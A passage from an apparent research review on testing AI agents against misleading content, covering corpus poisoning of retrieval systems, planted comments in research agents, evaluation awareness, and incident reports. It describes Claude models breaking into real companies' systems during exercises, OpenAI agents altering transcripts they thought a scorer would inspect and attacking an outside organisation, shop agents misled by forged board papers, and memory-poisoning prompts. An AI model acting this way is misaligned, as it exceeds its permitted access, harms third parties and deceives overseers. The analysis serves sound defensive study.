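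| Something to act on | Otherwise there is no action to score. | Confirm that the text gives a reason for an action that the agent's tools allow. |

Few studies have all six. Shah and Ozgur made sure that true articles contradicted the false one, but their agents could only answer a question. Wang and Saxena's traders could act, but had no second source to check a headline against.

A text can give an agent a reason to act without containing an instruction. For example, a false report of a chief executive's arrest is a reason to sell the company's shares.

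### Misleading texts that turned out to be true

Kanaan and colleagues found that a large corpus of supposed misinformation can contain almost nothing false and nothing to act on. Before writing the notices for their action tests, they built an automatic pipeline in which four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) wrote 10,794 texts under instructions to mislead readers about recent events. GPT-4o-mini then judged how credible each text would seem to an average reader and whether people would share it, and accepted 8,201 (76%).

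Two people audited 150 of the 8,201 accepted texts. They judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading, and none verifiably false. With a sample this small, the false share could still be as high as 2.5%, or about 200 texts. All eight misleading texts contained an invented statistic that the researchers had put in the prompt. The auditors often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, so those two counts are uncertain, but they agreed completely on which texts were a problem.

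A word-based check found that 94% of the accepted texts never addressed the reader and that none of the 10,794 gave a concrete instruction. Just over half contained several warnings about scams. Many of the models had therefore written about deception instead of attempting it.

Without the audit, the researchers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to spot new misinformation and that the prebunk was useless. The model rated genuine texts only 0.38 points higher than the generated ones on the seven-point credibility scale, compared with 2.18 points higher than archived false claims, but most of the generated texts were true and deserved a high rating. In a pilot, it went along with the generated texts in 14 of 25 trials without a prebunk and 13 of 25 with one. Those texts could hardly have shown a benefit, since they contained no harmful request to refuse.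 With 20 hand-written false claims that contained instructions, a prebunk cut the number of such trials from 18 to 13. These samples are too small to measure how well the defence works.

### How choosing for credibility removes scams

Filtering texts for apparent credibility can remove the most dangerous ones, those that tell the reader to do something. When Kanaan and colleagues held the topic and event fixed, the judge accepted 90% of third-person reports but only 45% of texts with instructions. They then asked for notices with instructions, and the judge accepted 77% to 88% of those on logistics topics, but 0 of 400 about consumer finance and 1 of 400 about disaster relief. The first batch, which came before these tests, doesn't show this effect because none of its candidates gave an instruction.

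Those last two topics supplied all 79 payment and credential notices in the final test, and the researchers had to override the judge to keep them. If they had followed the judge, the test would have lost nearly all its scams, yet most of the models would have had higher failure rates. Gemma-2-27B-IT, for example, acted on 72% of all the notices but 98% of the logistics ones. A filter can therefore raise the measured failure rate while removing evidence of how agents handle the most harmful requests.

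The question about sharing probably caused much of the problem. It led to most of the rejections in the first batch, and few people would repost a message demanding their own bank code. The judge was also a weak substitute for human readers, who rated the accepted texts only 0.29 points more trustworthy than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. In any case, a scammer doesn't need to convince the average reader, because a message sent to thousands pays off if a few believe it.

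Archives of real falsehoods also contain few requests. Kanaan and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of the archived claims that fact-checkers had rated false directly asked the reader to act (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 3.7%). Agents may still meet such requests often, because fact-checkers choose claims that spread in public, and their archives are a poor guide to private messages such as the phishing messages in an inbox.

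The notices in the final test did much better on the same checks. Two of the researchers examined 50 of them and agreed that 48 asserted something false and 48 gave a concrete instruction. Two notices named a real organisation by accident.

### From one target question to a whole corpus

Early work on corpus poisoning targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a model answers questions using passages retrieved from a collection. The attackers usually knew the question in advance. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes a 2023 method that altered individual tokens in a passage to make it resemble a set of expected queries. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports adding five texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, after which the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

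Five planted texts in a collection of 2.7 million are only about two in a million, but they can be most of what the model reads, because it reads only the few passages that the search returns. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the PoisonedRAG method works only when the planted texts outnumber those containing the right answer among the retrieved passages.

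In some later experiments, planted documents also make up a large share of the collection itself. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, planted one document for each of 100 questions from three datasets. They indexed only the genuine passages linked to those questions, which cut one dataset from 2,681,468 documents to between 115 and 127. They tested four small models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

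| Dataset | Genuine passages | Planted share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 44–47% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1% | 61–63% |

Success was lower where the planted share was lower, as expected if genuine passages compete for the model's attention. But the datasets also differ in the kinds of question they contain, so the share may not be the reason. Lu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as results for the full collections.

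In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave models three passages and varied how many were false, from none to all three. GPT-4o had answered 74 of 100 questions correctly with no passages. With three Wikipedia passages it got 28 of those 74 wrong, and with one, two and three false passages it got 31, 34 and 42 wrong. A tester who looked only at the all-false condition would blame misinformation for all 42 errors, although the model made 28 errors when no passage was false. Llama-3.1-8B was similar, with 42% wrong on clean passages and 56% on false ones. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically chosen Wikipedia passages may have been incomplete or slightly off the point. To separate such distraction from deception, a test needs a run with clean documents as well as a run with none.

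### Misleading posts that nobody planted

Researchers can collect material that already misleads instead of writing falsehoods. For *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called RAGuard from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They searched the discussion site Reddit for each claim and gathered 16,331 posts in all. GPT-4 then judged each claim from a single post, and the post counted as misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict. By this rule, 11.1% of the posts were misleading, 16.4% supported the right verdict and 72.5% were unrelated.

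RAGuard uses real posts with a natural mixture of opinion, half-truth and irrelevance, which makes it more natural than a corpus of invented articles. But it labels a post misleading if GPT-4 made a mistake after reading it, even if the post contains nothing false. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about the claim before reading the post. GPT-4o, a closely related model, got a third of the claims wrong without any posts. When a model is already wrong, a relevant post that fails to correct it will be labelled misleading even though it didn't cause the mistake.

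Zeng and colleagues tested eight models, all of them now old: OLMo-1B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini. The next table gives the accuracy of four of them.

| Model | No posts | Five posts found by search | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
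| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The alarming figures in the last column cover only the 788 claims that have a misleading post, and GPT-4's mistakes determined which ones. A fair baseline would be the models' accuracy on those same claims with no posts. The middle column, which uses the natural mixture of posts, is a better guide to ordinary use. There, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 12 percentage points for these models.

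In RAGuard, a modest share of misleading documents also led to frequent exposure. Only one post in nine was misleading, but when the system retrieved five posts per claim, 44.8% of claims came with at least one misleading post. Random selection would give almost the same figure, 44.5% (1 − 0.889⁵). When the system retrieved a single post, that post was misleading 21.3% of the time, nearly twice the share in the corpus. The posts that best match a claim are apparently more likely to mislead than a typical post.

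The models had only to call a claim true or false, so RAGuard leaves open what an agent would do after reading such posts.

### Short additions to pages that anyone can edit

An attacker on the open web can't add documents to a private collection and usually can't predict an agent's exact searches. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) looked for an attack that requires neither ability. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open research systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had an editable page that the system retrieved for two or more differently worded questions.

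The researchers then measured what a short addition to such a page would do, without changing the page itself. Software placed between the system and the search engine added a passage recommending an invented product or business, but only when a real search returned the chosen page. One version added about 13 words to the snippet that accompanies a search result. The other added about 130 words to the end of a full Reddit thread.

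| System and version | Search returned a chosen page | Report named the invention, if returned | Report named the invention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, snippet of one page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM, snippet of one page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink, snippet of one page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, three full threads | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM, three full threads | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
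| OmniThink, three full threads | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. Those figures match the middle column for snippets, which gives the share of reports that named the invention, counting only runs in which the search returned the page. Across all runs, the range is 22% to 37%.

The full-thread results are more realistic than the snippet results, because the software always put the new comment in the snippet, while a real search engine might leave it out. In the full threads, the planted words made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the retrieved text and came last, where some systems may cut them off. They still got the invention into 18% to 31% of reports.

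Exposure varied a lot by topic. For weight-loss supplements, almost no editable pages came up repeatedly, so an attacker would have had no good target. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, Co-STORM retrieved the altered content in 21.5% of runs and named a nonexistent compound in 10%.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a planted comment would survive moderation, or how long a search engine would take to index it. All three systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by late 2026. Commercial systems may differ greatly in their exposure to user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research, although a system can read a page without citing it.

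The planted text was a fairly good imitation. Software that measures how predictable a text is could tell altered snippets from genuine ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.62 to 0.68 where guessing scores 0.5. The altered snippets were more fluent, so a filter that rejects clumsy writing would have removed real people's comments first. But the study used invented products, so no other page could contradict the recommendation. The study therefore meets the requirement for a plausible route much better than the requirement for true evidence elsewhere.

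### Invented worlds, altered collections and live pages

As a test comes closer to resembling the real web, its designers can control less of it and have to be more careful about who else sees the false material.

| Material | Control | Realism | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented world | Testers know every fact and can change one thing at a time. | Sources have no history or reputation, and a model wrote all the text. | Nobody outside the test sees the falsehoods. |
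| Real collection with planted texts | Testers choose the falsehood but not the surrounding documents. | Genuine documents compete with false ones, often in unrealistic proportions. | Low risk if the collection stays offline. |
| Misleading posts found online | Testers must establish the truth separately. | Real people wrote the posts for their own reasons. | The testers create no new falsehoods, but they reuse people's posts. |
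| Live search results altered on the way to the agent | Testers control the planted text, but the results change over time. | The pages and rankings are real, but the planted edit may not survive in practice. | Other users see the original page. |
| Altered live pages | Other people can edit or remove the text. | The test includes moderation and indexing. | The text may deceive people and other agents, and archives may keep it. |

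Zhang and colleagues rejected altering live pages as unethical, so they couldn't fully test the two commercial systems. Intercepting the results keeps the falsehood away from the public with little loss of realism, so there is rarely a good reason to edit the page itself.

Different test materials can also measure different parts of the same risk, since an agent has to see a false page before the page can mislead it. Shah and Ozgur's false article always appeared in the results, so they measured only how well it misled. If a page misleads an agent 70% of the time when it always appears, but real searches return it in only 5% of runs, it would mislead the agent in 3.5% of runs overall. Intercepted live searches are better than an invented world for measuring how often an agent would see a false page, though an invented world is good for finding out why the agent believes it.

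### Agents that suspect a test

Even lifelike material may not produce lifelike conduct if the agent realises that it is in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which kind each was. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gets 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

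Part of this success may come from the mix of records. Chats made up 76% of the test records but 56% of the real ones, so a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60. The mix therefore leaves most of the result unexplained. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it during a task, just as an agent that doubts a notice when asked to rate it may not doubt it unprompted. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness.

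Developers report that models sometimes say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that scored Claude Haiku 4.5 on actions such as blackmail, because the model recognised the tests so often that Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative. Willison (2025) reproduces the relevant passage from the model's system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes significantly more spoken awareness of being tested than in earlier models.

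Models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned being tested in 1.1% of conversation turns, while its internal activity alone suggested awareness in another 6.5%. A tester who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of these turns.

For the same reason, a fall in how often models mention being tested is hard to interpret. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or its awareness might be less visible. This matters here because GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models in the tests with misleading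 charts and biased shops. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, similarly warned that if future models misbehave much less, it could be because they have learned to evade detection.

The same doubt applies to some of the best results. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

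### Which way the bias runs

An agent that suspects it is being tested may look harder for a trick and refuse a false invoice it would otherwise pay. Or it may decide that a simulated payment can't hurt anyone and send the money. Li and colleagues note that awareness of being tested can make an agent's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in use.

Let *w* be the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, *s* its rate of harmful execution in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. The tester observes

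*ws* + (1 − *w*)*u*.

Suppose the observed failure rate is 10% and the agent suspects a test in 40% of runs. If suspicion makes it careful, so that its failure rate in those runs (*s*) is 2%, then its rate in the other runs (*u*) is about 15%, and the test understates the risk by a third. If suspicion makes it careless, with *s* = 25%, then *u* is zero and every failure occurred in a run where the agent suspected a test. The observed rate is 10% in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell which one is true.

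If the agent acts differently in runs where it mentions a test, that wouldn't establish that suspicion caused the difference, because a badly made forgery can both arouse suspicion and be easy to refuse.

Paired runs help when a test's setting is artificial, such as a simulated shop, because the agent sees the setting in both runs, but they don't help when the planted item itself looks artificial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored false news marked as adversarial but often acted on it when it was blended in with other headlines. Paired runs with the marked version would have missed the effect of the blended version.

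### Checking for test recognition

The easiest check is to search traces for remarks about being tested, which gives a minimum estimate of how often agents recognise a test. OpenAI points out that models may stop writing down their reasoning about graders and oversight as training continues. For open-weight models, researchers can also look for signs of awareness in internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering that activity changed safety-related behaviour, which is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a remark in a trace.

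A tester can also give a separate copy of the agent the record of a run and ask whether it came from a test. Comparing its answers for clean and misleading runs would show whether the planted item reveals the test. The question itself may make the model suspect a test, but if it raises suspicion about equally for every record, the ranking of records stays the same. The wording also has to suit the model, since Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 on their scale.

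The most direct check is to change the details that look artificial. For example, a model could easily recognise the placeholder links and account numbers in Kanaan and colleagues' notices as signs of an exercise. Testers could use ordinary-looking addresses on websites they own in half the runs, then compare the rates of harmful and legitimate execution between the two halves. If neither rate differed, the placeholders probably weren't affecting the result.

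Li and colleagues recommend comparing a model's test runs with real sessions from the same family of models, because judgements of realism depend partly on which model produced the session. All the models they tested as judges rated sessions by Claude models as more like real use than sessions by GPT or Gemini models. Which model produced a session explained 11% of the variation in these judgements, when ideally it would explain none. Outside researchers often can't obtain such sessions for a model that has not yet been released.

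## Evidence from agents in use

An agent that wrongly suspects it is being tested can do real damage. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

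| Model | What it wrote about its target | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was an elaborate simulation. | It published a malicious software package in a public repository. | Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked a login that the model used to enter a security company's database. The repository removed the package within an hour. |
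| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, and nearby machines were other contestants' targets. | It broke into an outside organisation's system and copied files. | It recognised a real company's name and stopped. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but part of the exercise. | It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. | It stopped when the company's system no longer responded. |
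| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise. | It took control of an outside machine and read one person's details. | It used up its token budget. |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

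### Evidence that changed the words but not the action

Claude Mythos 5 encountered many signs that it was on the real internet. It wrote that the repository's protection against bots looked real. In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

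Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The original agent had described only about 1% that way, attributed 72% to the simulation, and not addressed whether the rest was real. The copies had an advantage because they were asked whether the evidence was real. Showing them output from an actual simulation would measure how often they mistake simulated output for real output.

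A second experiment came close to a set of paired runs. Anthropic returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

A model can write that something "might be real" while giving that a very low probability, so this may not show a complete disregard for the evidence. When Anthropic asked for a probability at one point in the run, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was then continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.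 So evidence could change the action, but the model needed far too much of it. If harming a real company is 99 times as bad as winning the exercise is good, the model should go ahead only when it is more than 99% sure that the target is simulated. Its first estimate implied that it was only 95% sure, so it should have stopped.

The model's answers also depended on when and how Anthropic asked. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. Over a wider set of questions, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer. Testers who each asked only once could therefore have reached very different conclusions about its stated belief.

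Claude Opus 4.7 had a different false premise. In copies of its run, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the system. Adding a record of a long-established business hardly changed how often it acted against the company's system (69% before, 67% after). Adding a banner that forbade access cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. A tester who varied only the evidence that the company was real would have concluded that evidence made no difference. The banner may have worked by correcting a false belief about permission, or because the model obeys explicit prohibitions.

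In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were fake. This time they were right, so their rates, like results from other tests that models recognise, are a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

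### A check that never took place

In another 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents shared a false belief about how their work would be graded. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the incident. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) draws on their report and compares the agents with people who lose their usual means of communication in a disaster.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software files and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined a several-day attack on an outside organisation. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, according to The Decoder.

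The agents had read in the test's documentation that a scorer would grade them. They concluded, and told one another, that it would inspect their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task legitimately. At least a fifth expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and the investigators found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The scorer existed but never inspected the transcripts, and passing the test didn't depend on them.

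Simon uses "belief" to mean a claim that the agents stated and used to guide their actions, without assuming that they felt conviction. The tampering is fairly good evidence of a belief in this sense, because an agent has little reason to alter a record that it thinks nobody will read. It is weaker evidence of how strong the belief was, because if tampering is easy, an agent might do it even when it thinks an inspection is unlikely.

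Agreement among the agents added little evidence. In the recorded exchanges, one agent asserted that there would be an inspection and another agreed, but neither had seen one. Around 19 agents began posting cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. A signature could expose an impostor but not an honest agent's mistake. Agreement among planted web pages creates the same problem, since an agent may count each repetition of a claim as separate evidence.

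The false belief explains the tampering better than it explains the attack. An agent could have known exactly how the scorer worked and still attacked an outside organisation to complete its task.

### Forged papers in a newsroom shop

In a series of trial shops, customers deceived the agent on purpose, mostly for fun, whereas nobody set out to deceive the models in the incidents above. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius choose stock, set prices and deal with customers by chat. Its instructions, quoted in part in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

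The first version, in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also acted on facts it had made up, at one point telling customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

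Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the team used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Anthropic then invited *The Wall Street Journal* to test both set-ups. Joanna Stern wrote the newspaper's account, which *To Vima* republished.

| Trial | False claim | What the agents said | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
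| Anthropic, second phase | A whole part of the company had voted for one employee's suggested name for the chief executive agent. | Claudius announced that the employee had been elected chief executive. | They let him take over, until the project's staff restored Seymour Cash. |
| Newsroom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The shop was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity, and had to stop charging. | Claudius agreed to comply. | Claudius cut every price to zero. |
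| Newsroom, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. | Claudius passed on the news, and Seymour Cash accepted it after some discussion. | They made everything free again. |

The last case is the clearest example of false evidence leading to a harmful action. The two agents had been refusing price cuts and special orders before a reporter gave Claudius a forged document about the company's legal purpose and made-up minutes of a board meeting. The papers went beyond a request for free snacks by giving the agents a reason to think that someone with authority had ordered the giveaway.

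Still, the trial doesn't show that the agents would have refused to give the stock away without the forgery. Reporters had been pressing them for concessions throughout, and Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a long history of messages may have made Claudius lose track of its priorities. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems in its own offices. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to restart the agents from the same point, give some the forged minutes and others the same request without them, and compare how many in each group gave the stock away. A genuine board decision would also be a useful comparison, because the agents ought to obey one.

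Claudius had already lost more than $1,000 under the older model before the reporter produced the forged board papers, so the forgery did less damage than short summaries of the trial might suggest. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the model in the trial had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use.

### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Businesses have also tried to influence assistants that people use every day. Microsoft (2026) found web pages and emails with "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source.

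Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Some of them also tried to store advertising copy in the assistant's memory.

These buttons deliver a prompt injection, but if it works, the note it leaves in the assistant's memory is closer to misleading content. Weeks later, the assistant may read that note as its user's own preference and recommend the company, even though the page it is reading contains no instructions. A test that checks the agent's behavior only in the session with the click would miss this.

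Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or whether anyone received a biased recommendation or bought anything. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

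### Where these cases fall among agent traps

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind catalogue by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, defines a trap as hostile content designed to manipulate, deceive or exploit an agent that visits it. It classes hidden instructions as content injection traps and misleading content as semantic manipulation traps. Its six types also include cognitive state traps, which, as The Decoder explains, exploit the memory an agent keeps between sessions, and behavioural control traps, which hijack the agent's actions.

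The forged board papers fit best under semantic manipulation, because they worked by changing what the agents believed. The "Summarize with AI" buttons combine two types, since they hide an instruction from the user and are meant to plant a lasting memory in the AI. A single attack can therefore belong to one class because of how it is delivered and to another because of what it changes.

The most serious incidents fall outside the definition, because nobody designed the false statement about internet access to manipulate Claude or planted the idea that a scorer would read transcripts. An operator who guarded only against hostile content would miss false premises in their own instructions and documentation. An agent may find these harder to question, because it is supposed to trust its operator more than a web page.

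### What case reports leave out

A case report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often, and it may not show what the same agent would usually do in the same position. In Anthropic's account, the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run made it look more responsible than it usually is in that position.

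Most cases also have no clean counterpart. Anthropic could partly make up for this by editing its records and rerunning the models, because it had full transcripts and access to the models. Outsiders can't do the same for the OpenAI incident. Simon notes that the transcripts are sealed, that OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that it could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents left about 17,000 edits on a disused programming wiki. Those edits are public, so anyone can recount and reclassify them.

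Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, and they may not find them all. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from unrelated kinds of work, and found no other incidents as serious.

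These totals alone don't give a failure rate. The first three incidents involved six runs, or one in about 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. All four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million of the transcripts in the second. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mostly because the second search added many runs in which the model had little or no chance to attack a real system. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of runs in which a model that had been told it was offline actually reached a real system, and Anthropic doesn't give that number.

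Secondary records can introduce further errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that over 50 companies were involved, apparently confusing the number of prompts with the number of companies. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) combines the office and newsroom shops in one short summary, so a reader can't tell which model lost the $1,000. Both summaries are labeled as AI-generated.

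### The logs needed for a rate

An action-level rate is the number of times agents took the wrong action on false material, divided by the number of times they read such material and could have acted on it. An operator would need several kinds of records to compute this rate.

| Record | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| A copy of what the agent read, with its source and the time | Pages change, and someone has to judge later whether the material was false. |
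| The user's request, the agent's instructions and its saved memories | A harmful action may come from obedience or an old planted preference. |
| Every tool call, with its details and whether it went through | An attempted payment and a completed one cause different harm. |
| Refusals, questions and warnings to the user | Without them, the operator sees the failures but not the occasions when the agent behaved well. |
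| The agent's written reasoning, stored separately from its actions | A reviewer may need to judge the actions without reading the agent's excuses. |
| The version of the model and the agent program | An update can change the rate. |
| What happened afterwards | A refunded payment costs less than a lost one. |

Anthropic's monitoring shows why it helps to store the reasoning separately. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, but about half when the reasoning was removed. With the internal research model, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the model's attack if the model hadn't written about the harm. Reviewers should therefore look at each run both with and without the reasoning.

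None of these case reports measures how often agents acted on false material. The shop trials come closest. Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total, but doesn't say how many of the requests rested on a false claim. Anthropic has also published a related figure from training. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and in those episodes they were. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to make such counts themselves by running automated classifiers over a developer's training data.

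Even with complete logs, someone has to find the false items. Suppose a company's agents handle a million payment requests, and customers complain about 40 false ones that the agents paid. Staff check a random 10,000 requests and find 10 false ones, of which the agents paid one. The best estimate is that the agents saw 1,000 false requests and paid 100, which would mean complaints revealed fewer than half of the bad payments. But one payment among ten false requests is compatible with a true payment rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. If staff checked 100,000 requests and found that the agents had paid 10 of 100 false ones, the range would narrow to 5% to 18%.

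The company could more cheaply send its agents false requests of its own, as many employers do in phishing drills, and have any payments go to an account it controls. It would then know exactly how many false requests the agents saw, and it could pair each one with a genuine request. The resulting rate would apply only to forgeries about as convincing as those its staff wrote.
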